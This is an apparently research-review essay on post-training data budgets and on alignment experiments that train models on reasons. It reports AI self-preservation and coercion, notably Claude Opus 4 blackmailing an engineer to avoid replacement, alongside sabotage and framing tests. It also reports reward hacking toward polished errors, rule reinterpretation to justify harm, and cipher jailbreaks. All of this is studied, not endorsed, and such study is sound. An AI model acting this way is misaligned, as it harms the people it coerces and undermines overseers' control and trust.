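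Comparisons are noisy, though. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they chose independently and were equally accurate, each would pick the better response about 84% of the time. A label that reliable carries about 0.36 bits of information, compared with one bit for an error-free choice between two equally likely options. Close pairs are harder still. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched its annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or unsure, barely above chance.

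Preference data can make a model better than the people who wrote its demonstrations. SFT limits a model to roughly the quality of the demonstrators' best writing, but a model will sometimes sample a response that is better. Suppose this happens 5% of the time. About 10% of pairs will then contain at least one such response, and an annotator who recognises it can make the model more likely to produce it, even if the annotator couldn't have written it. Over several rounds, rare responses can become typical. *Llama 2* suggests that this is how language models came to write better than human annotators on some tasks, but it offers no controlled comparison.

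The same process can also favour responses that merely look better. Suppose annotators choose a polished wrong solution over a clumsy correct one 60% of the time. Random mistakes would cancel out over many labels, but this bias is systematic, so more labels only reinforce the reward model's wrong ranking. Training then moves the language model toward polished errors. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores higher on a flawed reward while performing worse. Penalizing the model for moving away from its SFT version, as Ouyang and colleagues did, slows the drift but can't correct the annotators' mistaken preference.

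### More than 1,000 fine-tuning runs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments, splitting budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO. The SFT share was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or zero. With a budget of 10,000 and a 25% SFT share, for instance, the model trained first on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preference pairs. The researchers mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and checked the results on smaller versions.

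| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posts with summaries | Human comparisons of summaries | Win rate against a reference summary, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | Highest-rated responses in the HelpSteer datasets | Highest- and lowest-rated responses | Win rate against a reference response, judged by GPT-4o |
| Following instructions | Tulu 3 examples | Tulu 3 pairs | IFEval, which checks explicit instructions |
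| School mathematics | GPT-4o's correct solutions to GSM8K problems | A Llama model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | GSM8K accuracy |

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, larger shares of preference data usually gave better results, and three pairs for every demonstration often worked well. A good split could help more than extra data. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share. The pattern was similar when KTO, which also trains on preference data without a separate reward model, replaced DPO.

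The gains were smallest on mathematics, where derivations matter most, and even the best mixture was only modestly better there than SFT alone. A developer would have to weigh that improvement against the work of running a second annotation project and a second training stage.

The helpfulness task also doesn't fully separate writing from judging. Its demonstrations were the highest-rated responses, so someone had to judge several responses to get each demonstration.

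### The cold-start problem

Preference tuning without SFT did poorly, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. Small models improved little or not at all on any task. With enough preference pairs, larger models got better at summarizing and following instructions but improved only modestly at mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before preference tuning raised performance on tests like GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

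The researchers read 50 responses from each of several models to find out why. The base model often gave a bare answer even though the prompt specified numbered steps. After 10,000 preference pairs and no SFT, the model attempted more steps, but it didn't learn the exact format and its accuracy barely improved. Its responses averaged 568 characters, compared with 289 for the base model and 457 for the training data, and the extra text was often rambling. A model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 pairs averaged 446 characters and mostly followed the format.

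In one test question, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost 33 + 66 + 5 = $104. The base model answered $200. After 10,000 preference pairs and no SFT, the model set up the problem wrongly and kept repeating one line. After 1,000 demonstrations alone, it laid out the steps neatly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it and got $94. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs, it got $104. This is one hand-picked example, but it illustrates Raghavendra's explanation of the general pattern in *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, which is that once SFT has taught the style, the weaker signal from later training can improve the reasoning.

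The proposed cause is that DPO ties the model to its reference model. For a given reward *r*, the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Preference training multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose the reference is a base model that writes out its steps in only one response in 1,000. The reward for step-by-step responses must then exceed that of the usual responses by β ln 999, or about 6.9β, before the model writes them half the time. If SFT comes first, the fine-tuned model becomes the reference, and step-by-step responses are already common enough not to need this extra reward.

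This is probably not the full explanation. The experiments used a β of 0.1, so the required advantage in this example is only 0.69. A style has that advantage if annotators prefer it in two-thirds of pairs. Reducing β, which weakens the tie to the reference, improved accuracy on mathematics only slightly.

The preference pairs may be the other cause. Raghavendra and colleagues sampled the mathematics responses from a Llama model they had already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, so most pairs presumably contained two step-by-step solutions. Such pairs provide no direct evidence that steps are better than a bare answer, and much of the effect of their shared format cancels out.

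The loss can also fall mainly because the rejected response becomes less likely. If the base model almost never wrote the preferred response, even a sevenfold increase in its probability leaves it very rare.

The runs without SFT also depended on demonstrations, because the model that wrote the responses in the pairs had been trained on 1,000 of them, which the budget didn't include.

### Cheap examples and expert prices

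The results so far count a demonstration and a preference pair as one example each, regardless of cost. GPT-4o produced the mathematics data for $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label, a ratio of about 2:1. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They put the ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but these figures give ratios from 1.5:1 to 0.75:1.

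They then tested price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 on mathematics and instruction following. At most of these prices, spending more on preference data after some initial SFT worked best. SFT was the better purchase only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

Expert derivations may fall outside that range. By the cost formula, an accepted derivation costs $375. If an expert who earns $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to compare two solutions, the comparison costs $25, so a derivation costs 15 times as much as a comparison.

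However, the $375 includes reviewers and rejected work, unlike the $25. Writing alone costs $200, which makes the ratio 8:1. If two experts judge each pair, the ratio with the full $375 is 7.5:1. Both ratios are within the tested range. The 15 minutes is also only an assumption. An expert who has to solve the problem before judging the pair may need two hours, and the ratio then falls below 2:1.

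At 15:1, a small share of the examples can take up most of the money. The table shows what 10,000 examples would cost.

| Derivations | Comparisons | Total cost | Share of money spent on derivations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 9,900 | $285,000 | 13% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 9,000 | $600,000 | 63% |
| 2,500 (25%) | 7,500 | $1,125,000 | 83% |

The advice to give SFT a tenth of the budget therefore means very different things depending on whether the developer counts examples or dollars. A tenth of $600,000 would buy 160 derivations, and the rest would buy 21,600 comparisons.

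A developer may not need experts to solve the cold-start problem. If the first demonstrations mainly teach the model to write out steps in a certain format, model-written solutions to easy problems should work. At GPT-4o's price, 1,000 of them cost $2.30. The developer could save the experts for problems where the content of the steps matters.

The experiments can't show how well that would work. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and both preference methods were offline, meaning they trained on a fixed set of responses. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics demonstrations, graded the mathematics pairs and judged two of the other tasks, so its biases could affect both the training and the scores. GSM8K's original human-written solutions did give similar results to GPT-4o's as the dataset grew. But those are short solutions to school problems, and they are much easier to compare than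 research-level proofs.

### How precise the split has to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, ran a similar comparison on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They asked how far a developer can depart from the best budget split without losing much performance. With a 10% tolerance, meaning a score at least 90% of the best, near-optimal splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The near-optimal range generally widened as they raised the price of a demonstration from one to ten times that of a preference pair.

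A 10% tolerance is generous, since a split that scored 72% on GSM8K would count as near-optimal if the best split scored 80%. Splits can also look equally good because none of them helps much. Training raised Qwen2.5 7B's helpfulness score only from about 2.0 to 2.3. The choice of split mattered more with a 5% tolerance. For Llama models, an even split between SFT and DPO was then near-optimal in only 20% of the cases tested on helpfulness and 40% to 60% of the cases tested on instruction following.

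Wang and colleagues recommend testing five splits on a small model to choose one for the large model. In the helpfulness cases where an even split usually failed, this found a near-optimal split 95% of the time, for about $2 of computation. The method saves computation but not annotation, because testing all five splits at the full budget includes one run on demonstrations alone and one on preference data alone. The developer therefore needs both complete datasets before choosing how much of each to buy, which is reasonable for synthetic data but not for expert derivations. The main analysis also omits budgets below 5,000 examples because their results were noisy. At $375 each, 5,000 derivations would cost almost $1.9 million.

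### Comparisons that use online reinforcement learning

Online methods such as GRPO train a model on its own new attempts instead of a fixed set of responses. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with GRPO and again found that a broad range of splits worked well, though the results were somewhat noisier.

*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a larger benefit from combining the two stages. The task was to predict protein functions, with a fixed budget of 20,000 examples. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true functions found.

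| SFT examples | Reinforcement learning examples | F1 on familiar kinds of data | F1 on unfamiliar kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| 8,000 | 12,000 | 0.917 | 0.936 |

SFT alone also did poorly. The table has no results between zero and 4,000 SFT examples, so a few hundred might have worked as well as 4,000.

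In another experiment, nearly all the improvement came from demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model the settings and logs of faulty AI training jobs and asked it to diagnose them. A program scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1, with partial credit. On the harder test set, SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised the average score from 0.309 to 0.828. A further 60 steps of GRPO raised it to 0.830, a difference that could be due to chance. Without SFT, 60 steps of GRPO raised the average score only to 0.325.

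After SFT, the model hadn't fully mastered 160 problems, and on 95 of them it got the same score in all three test attempts. It was probably repeating the same mistakes. Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that this left GRPO little to learn from, since GRPO needs some attempts to score better than others. If they are right, reinforcement learning should add more when a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

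The experiment is small, and its setup favours demonstrations. The program that generated the problems also supplied perfect answers at no cost, and GRPO used at most 960 prompts, far fewer than the 16,000 examples in the protein study. The whole project used $8.69 of computation. The experiment is good evidence for buying demonstrations first when they are cheap, but it doesn't show what longer reinforcement learning would have added.

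In both studies, reinforcement learning works badly without some SFT first. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, show why in a simplified setting. A learner makes *T* yes-or-no decisions in a row. SFT corrects each decision separately, while reinforcement learning gives a reward only if all of them are right. If the learner gets each decision right with probability *P*, it earns a reward with probability *P^T*. With six decisions, that is 1.6% of the time when *P* is 0.5 and 26% when *P* is 0.8. A short period of SFT can therefore avoid a long initial stretch in which rewards are too rare for the learner to improve much. The researchers saw the same effect when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K.

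In this model, the more errors the demonstrations contain, the more of the computation should go to reinforcement learning. That makes sense, but the model assumes that rewards contain no errors, which is nearly true of automatic checks on numerical answers but not of expert preferences.

Variety among the demonstrations may matter too. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes that SFT on successful solutions is least efficient when those solutions differ widely. In its analysis, they differ most when the length limit is roughly the length a solution needs, which is also when reinforcement learning is most efficient.

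*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that the model with the best score after SFT typically isn't the best one after reinforcement learning, so a developer who plans to use both stages shouldn't choose the number of demonstrations by the score after SFT. It also found that, for the same amount of computation, a few passes over a smaller set of demonstrations gave better results than one pass over a larger set, both after SFT and after reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for anyone who can afford only a small set of derivations, since reusing them costs almost nothing.

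### Preference pairs made from a few demonstrations

Demonstrations can also supply preference data without anyone judging pairs. In Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, the method is called DITTO, and it needs fewer than ten demonstrations:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write several responses to each of the same prompts.
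3. Treat each demonstration as better than all of the model's responses, and train on these pairs with DPO.
4. Repeat with new responses from the updated model.

Seven demonstrations, with ten responses to each prompt, give 70 pairs per round. Most pairs in each training batch compare a demonstration with one of the latest responses. Another 20% compare a demonstration with a response from an earlier round, and 10% compare a later response with an earlier one, on the assumption that the model has been improving.

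Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on imitating individual authors' emails, articles and blog posts. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DITTO's win rate was on average 11 points higher than SFT's and 33 points higher than when examples were put in the prompt. In a study with 16 people, it beat SFT by 12 points. They also proved that, under certain conditions, DITTO can do better than the demonstrator. SFT only imitates the demonstrations, while DITTO also learns by comparing them with worse responses.

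They also found that a person needed roughly a tenth as many demonstrations as pairwise judgments to get a comparable result. If that held for derivations, a derivation would be the better purchase whenever it cost less than about ten comparisons. The developer would then do better to buy derivations at a price ratio of 8:1 and comparisons at 15:1. But the tenfold figure comes from matching one person's writing style, and there is no similar measurement for mathematics or medicine.

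DITTO also assumes that every demonstration is better than every response from the model. This is reasonable when a user wants emails in their own style, because the user's writing defines what is good. It is less safe for derivations. If a model already solves a problem 30% of the time, about three in ten of the responses DITTO treats as worse will be correct, and training will make them less likely. The same concern applies to ordinary chat, because Meta found that its model often wrote as well as its annotators.

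The assumption is safest on problems that the model always gets wrong, where RLVR also has no correct attempts to reinforce. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) adds a DPO loss to RLVR, with a few randomly chosen demonstrations as the preferred responses and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. The model can then learn from a demonstration even when all its attempts fail, and most of the training data need only a question and a checkable answer. Online forums have many such questions and answers, but their worked solutions usually need filtering or rewriting before they can serve as demonstrations.

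## Alignment experiments that train on reasons as well as behaviour

A model trained on one example of refusing to blackmail an engineer might learn to avoid mentioning affairs, to avoid making threats by email, or to avoid using private information to coerce someone. All three rules fit the example, but only the last covers a threat made in a chat window to release someone's medical records. If the example also gives the reason for the refusal, the first two rules fit it less well, just as a written derivation rules out mistakes that happen to produce the right answer.

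Several AI developers have tested whether reasons help in this way. Their aim is alignment, meaning that a model acts on the values its developers intended, including in situations the training data never covered. In the most informative experiments, models trained on reasons behaved better in new situations than models trained on good behaviour alone. But language models wrote almost all of those reasons, so the results provide little evidence for hiring experts to write them.

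### Reasoning about written safety policies

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts from a weakness of ordinary safety training. A model that sees only labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which takes many examples and leaves borderline cases unclear. For its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI trained on reasoning about the standard itself:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
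2. Put the relevant part of a written safety policy in the prompt, and have a model reason about a request and answer it.
3. Filter the results with a reward model that can see the policy, delete the policy from the prompts, and fine-tune on what remains. The model then has to recall the policy unaided.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple cipher, how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping with crimes and declines. People wrote the policies, but nobody had to write or label the reasoning or the answers. OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o at answering harmless requests and at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 also reasoned before answering, so we can't tell from this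 comparison how much the policies contributed.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried a much smaller version of the method in *STAR-1*. They collected about 41,000 harmful requests, sorted them into eight categories such as privacy and self-harm, and drew up a policy for each category from AI companies' published rules. They then had DeepSeek-R1 reason through each request, given the relevant policy. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. They selected 1,000 of these, keeping a mix of topics and sources, and used them to fine-tune five reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

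In the table, safety is the average share of safe responses on four tests, and reasoning is average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, code and specialist knowledge.

| Distilled model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
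| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Safety scores rose by 40 points on average and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. The distilled models had started with low safety scores, and most of the gain only brought them up to the level of ordinary assistants from the same model families, which don't write long traces and already scored between 80.7% and 88.0%. Careful selection seems to have mattered more than quantity, as it did for s1. Training on 40,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier collection of safety reasoning, brought the two smallest models to only about 71% on safety.

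The reasoning tests also don't show that the training makes models refuse too many harmless requests. Two of the fine-tuned models answered only 68.9% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. When Wang and colleagues added harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones to the training data, that figure rose to 78.1%, but the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

They also trained models on the answers alone. Safety fell to 54.1%, 79.2% and 89.5% for the distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. But three ordinary assistants did better without the reasoning. Qwen 7B, for example, scored 97.5% without it and 93.8% with it.

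The difference may have more to do with format than with moral understanding. A reasoning model writes a trace before its answer, and examples without a trace don't train it to use one to recognise a harmful request. For an ordinary assistant, the trace is unfamiliar text to imitate. A model can also score well on these safety tests just by refusing, which doesn't require much understanding of the reasons.

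### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A temptation that arises mid-task is harder to resist. Fortune (2025) described a fictional scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, Opus threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

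In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this test and two similar ones, in which the model had a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved. The rates below are averages over the three tests, though people sometimes misquote them as blackmail rates.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
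|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Situations like the tests, good behaviour with deliberation about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Comparing the second and third rows bears most directly on reasons. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, so the model saw equally good conduct in both datasets. To get fuller explanations, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote, then deleted those instructions before training. The best instructions told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people.

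One transcript written without these instructions analyses the assistant's goals at length, then dismisses sabotage in a sentence. In a transcript written with them, the assistant reasons that changing the performance data would falsify records, and looks for proper channels to challenge an unfair comparison. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference in results, which persisted when every dataset contained 8,000 transcripts. But the instructions named particular values as well as encouraging deliberation, so some of the improvement may come from those values rather than from explanation itself.

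The advice dataset is the closest parallel to a derivation that carries over to new problems. In it, the user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, wants automated defences to act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier accidental blackout, and suggests letting software act alone only where the action is easy to reverse. These examples gave the model no practice at resisting a temptation of its own, yet in the blackmail test after this training, it considered using the affair as leverage and rejected this as coercion.

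The claim that this dataset was 28 times as efficient is based on its having 3 million tokens, against 85 million in the larger set. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the 28-times figure soon after the 3% result, but the dataset that produced that result was only about ten times as large as this one. Kutasov and colleagues also write in one place that the advice data reduced misbehaviour to zero, while their other figures imply about 1%.

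Claude Sonnet 4, not a human expert, wrote the advice. It invented the dilemmas, drafted the users' messages, answered them and then revised its answers. While revising, it could see the relevant part of Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how its models should think and behave. Most of the reduction in misbehaviour came from revising the answers. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Skipping the revision of the users' messages made almost no difference.

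The method resembles DAIL, with the constitution in place of an expert's solution. The same model wrote the text and learned from it, so the text was presumably also in-distribution. Training on in-distribution text often helped in the comparisons of human-written and model-written solutions.

Kutasov and colleagues used SFT on both the small and large datasets, and both contained demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't test demonstrations against preference data either. They also tried using a preference model's scores to choose which transcripts to keep, which worked worse than filtering by behaviour, but this is only another way of selecting demonstrations.

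Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* came closer to a direct comparison when it adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers paired each good response with one written without instructions about the desired trait, and trained on the pairs with a variant of DPO. The results were slightly but not consistently better than with SFT, and the training was harder to keep stable. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected responses extremely unlikely without making the good ones more likely. Unlike the experiments that split a fixed budget between demonstrations and preferences, this one didn't account for the cost of the data.

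Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment, because three tests are a narrow basis for judging a model's values. The model trained on advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misbehaviour, ahead of the one trained on 85 million tokens of situations resembling the tests. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. That record is weaker evidence of generalization, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the test, and later models may have read about it during pretraining. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5.

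### Explaining the principles before showing the behaviour

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) teaches reasons separately from demonstrations, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, such as Claude's constitution. In the added stage, the model trains on a varied collection of model-written documents that discuss the specification. It then trains on demonstrations during fine-tuning.

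Their simplest experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One trained on documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. The other trained on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political and cultural questions.

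The demonstrations were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations learned the values less well. This is probably the clearest evidence that reasons can determine what a model learns from an ambiguous example.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a harder problem. They wrote a specification that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were ordinary conversations. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent, found out that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

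| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misbehaviour | Qwen3-32B misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row reproduces only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI added. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar result. This comparison doesn't count the documents, which came to 41 million tokens. The advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 almost stopped misbehaving whether or not it had been trained on the documents.

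Li and colleagues also compared adding reasons with adding detail. They expanded five rules, once with explanations of why each rule exists and once with more specific subrules. The two versions were equally long, and the training data contained the same number of tokens. Both led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules, so the subrules helped as well as the reasons.

The explanations did clearly work better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time after training on the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

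Training a model on documents about good AI behaviour doesn't always make it behave better. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on a model similar in size to o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, and another on the same number about systems that chose badly. Both then went through standard training in mathematics and coding. The first version did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but on realistic tasks with tools, neither differed significantly from a version trained without such documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples.

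These documents explained why the AI avoided the alternative, so including reasons isn't enough. The outcome may have differed because OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so no later demonstrations connected the stories to the model's own conduct. In Li and colleagues' experiments too, the documents alone had far less effect than documents and demonstrations together. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour.

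Google DeepMind's results fall in between. Demonstrations improved Gemini on all four safety tests, each of which differed from the training conversations, and documents improved it further on most of them. But the researchers spent many weeks getting poor results from documents, which often severely reduced the model's general ability, before they found a method that worked.

### The few cases in which people wrote the reasoning

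There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which a developer trained a model on a substantial body of moral reasoning written by ethicists or other experts. The nearest example is Solaiman and Dennison's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 80 answers, each 40 to 340 words long and written by a professional writer. Seventy answered broad questions, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten addressed topics on which the model had done badly. For those ten, Solaiman and Dennison supplied outlines based on positions they had chosen. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explains that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

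Human raters judged that the fine-tuned models' answers matched the chosen positions better, especially for the largest models. On most tests of general ability, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy. Fine-tuning on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia reduced toxic language less than fine-tuning on the answers did, so good prose alone doesn't explain the improvement. Eighty human-written answers can therefore change a model's expressed values. But the answers mostly state and explain a position rather than work through a decision, and the study didn't compare them with model-written ones.

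*Beyond Preferences* (2026) takes its principles from reasons that people gave for their own views, but a Mistral model writes the answers, criticises them in light of a principle and revises them. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. Eleven experts also wrote roughly 120 pieces of moral reasoning of around 500 words each. These are close to derivations, but the researchers used them to check the criteria, not to train a model.

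This gap matters because the results for mathematics may not carry over to ethics. Experts in ethics might notice considerations that models miss, or their writing might have the same unfamiliar style and missing steps as human solutions to competition problems. *MoReBench* found that scores on mathematics, coding and science tests don't predict how well a model reasons about moral dilemmas, which is one reason to test ethics separately.

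### Values without an answer key

Developers can discard mathematical derivations that reach a wrong answer. Most moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so developers can't filter training data about them in this way or use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

One response is to calculate the answers from a formal theory. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this for versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The moral agent in the paper gives equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does.

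Suppose a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both betray, and 4 for betraying someone who cooperates. Against a cooperative partner, a selfish player betrays, because 4 is more than 3. For the moral agent, cooperating is worth 3, and betraying is worth half of 4 plus half of the 1 it would get if both betrayed, or 2.5, so it cooperates. Every training example can then contain a correct answer and a worked explanation. But the calculation is only as good as the theory and the equal weights, and choosing those is the moral question people disagree about.

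*MoralReason* (2025) trains models to follow a chosen moral theory without claiming that the theory is right. It adds utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning to 680 dilemmas, then uses reinforcement learning to reward both the decision and the style of reasoning. The training carried over to new dilemmas, more strongly for utilitarian reasoning than for deontological. So a model can learn to apply a moral theory to unfamiliar cases, much as it learns a method in mathematics.

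Another approach is to judge the reasoning rather than the conclusion. In *MoReBench*, a criterion might require a response to identify the people whom a decision affects or to explain how it weighs two duties. When experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, the two sides scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. This suggests that a rubric can reward good moral reasoning without favouring one answer.

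However, a perfect score would have been 1, so careful arguments by experts missed a good deal of what other experts had listed as important. The 500-word length may explain some of the gap, but disagreement about what matters probably contributes too. *MoReBench* had a second expert review each rubric, which broadens the range of views only a little.

People can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore measures agreement on verdicts separately from agreement on grounds, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. Suppose two experts both condemn breaking a promise, one because it hurts someone and the other because promises are binding. They will disagree about a broken promise that nobody discovers. The developer will see this difference, and have to decide what to do about it, only if the dataset includes the experts' reasons.

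That decision can affect many users, because a small dataset gives a few authors a lot of influence. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that their positions reflected "one cultural lens", shaped by American law and industry. They thought that other groups could make their own small datasets cheaply, but that covering many cultures would be difficult and that settling on positions for a large group could marginalise its minorities. Preference data can concentrate influence too, since OpenAI's labels for InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors. Outsiders can at least read written principles and object to them, which is hard to do with a million unexplained choices between two responses.

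Small datasets can also teach a model habits that nobody intended. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples of it doing so. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers now have a model search whole batches of training conversations for overused patterns. A model could pick up a single expert's habits of moral argument in the same way, and a reviewer reading one response at a time would be unlikely to notice.

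### Good reasons without good behaviour

A model might also learn to write good reasons without acting on them. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), smaller models learned to reason about safety policies from larger models' traces, but they still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests, often after what looked like proper reasoning. For many of these requests, more than half of eight sampled responses were safe, so the training had made safe answers likely but not reliable.

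The model's internal state during unsafe responses was also the most similar to its state before training. Choosing, from eight responses, the one whose internal state was least similar cut the success rate of attacks by about 28% to 35%, but reduced general ability somewhat. This suggests that the old behaviour remained alongside the new way of reasoning.

Knowing the right principles isn't enough either. Google DeepMind's early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that the model hadn't fully adopted Claude's values.

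Mathematics allows a more exact test of whether a right answer comes with sound reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues ran such a test in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), using artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on only valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems within that range, nearly every right answer came with a valid reasoning trace. On problems with 23 operations, the model got 58% right, and 31.6% of those right answers had invalid traces.

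Just over half of the invalid traces had correct arithmetic and no undefined terms. They usually used the wrong quantity, an error that a reader checking only the arithmetic would miss. In a problem about manatees in a salt marsh, for instance, two different quantities both equal 21, so a trace can use the wrong one and still reach the right total.

Puduppully and colleagues also deliberately damaged the training traces. When they scrambled the opening part of each trace, about a tenth of its sentences, the model was as accurate as before, even on the hardest problems, although none of its traces was valid. When they paired each problem with a trace from an unrelated one, the model correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, compared with 88% for a model trained on answers alone, so the mismatched traces apparently didn't help. On longer problems, the model trained on mismatched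 traces did little better than one that always answered zero.

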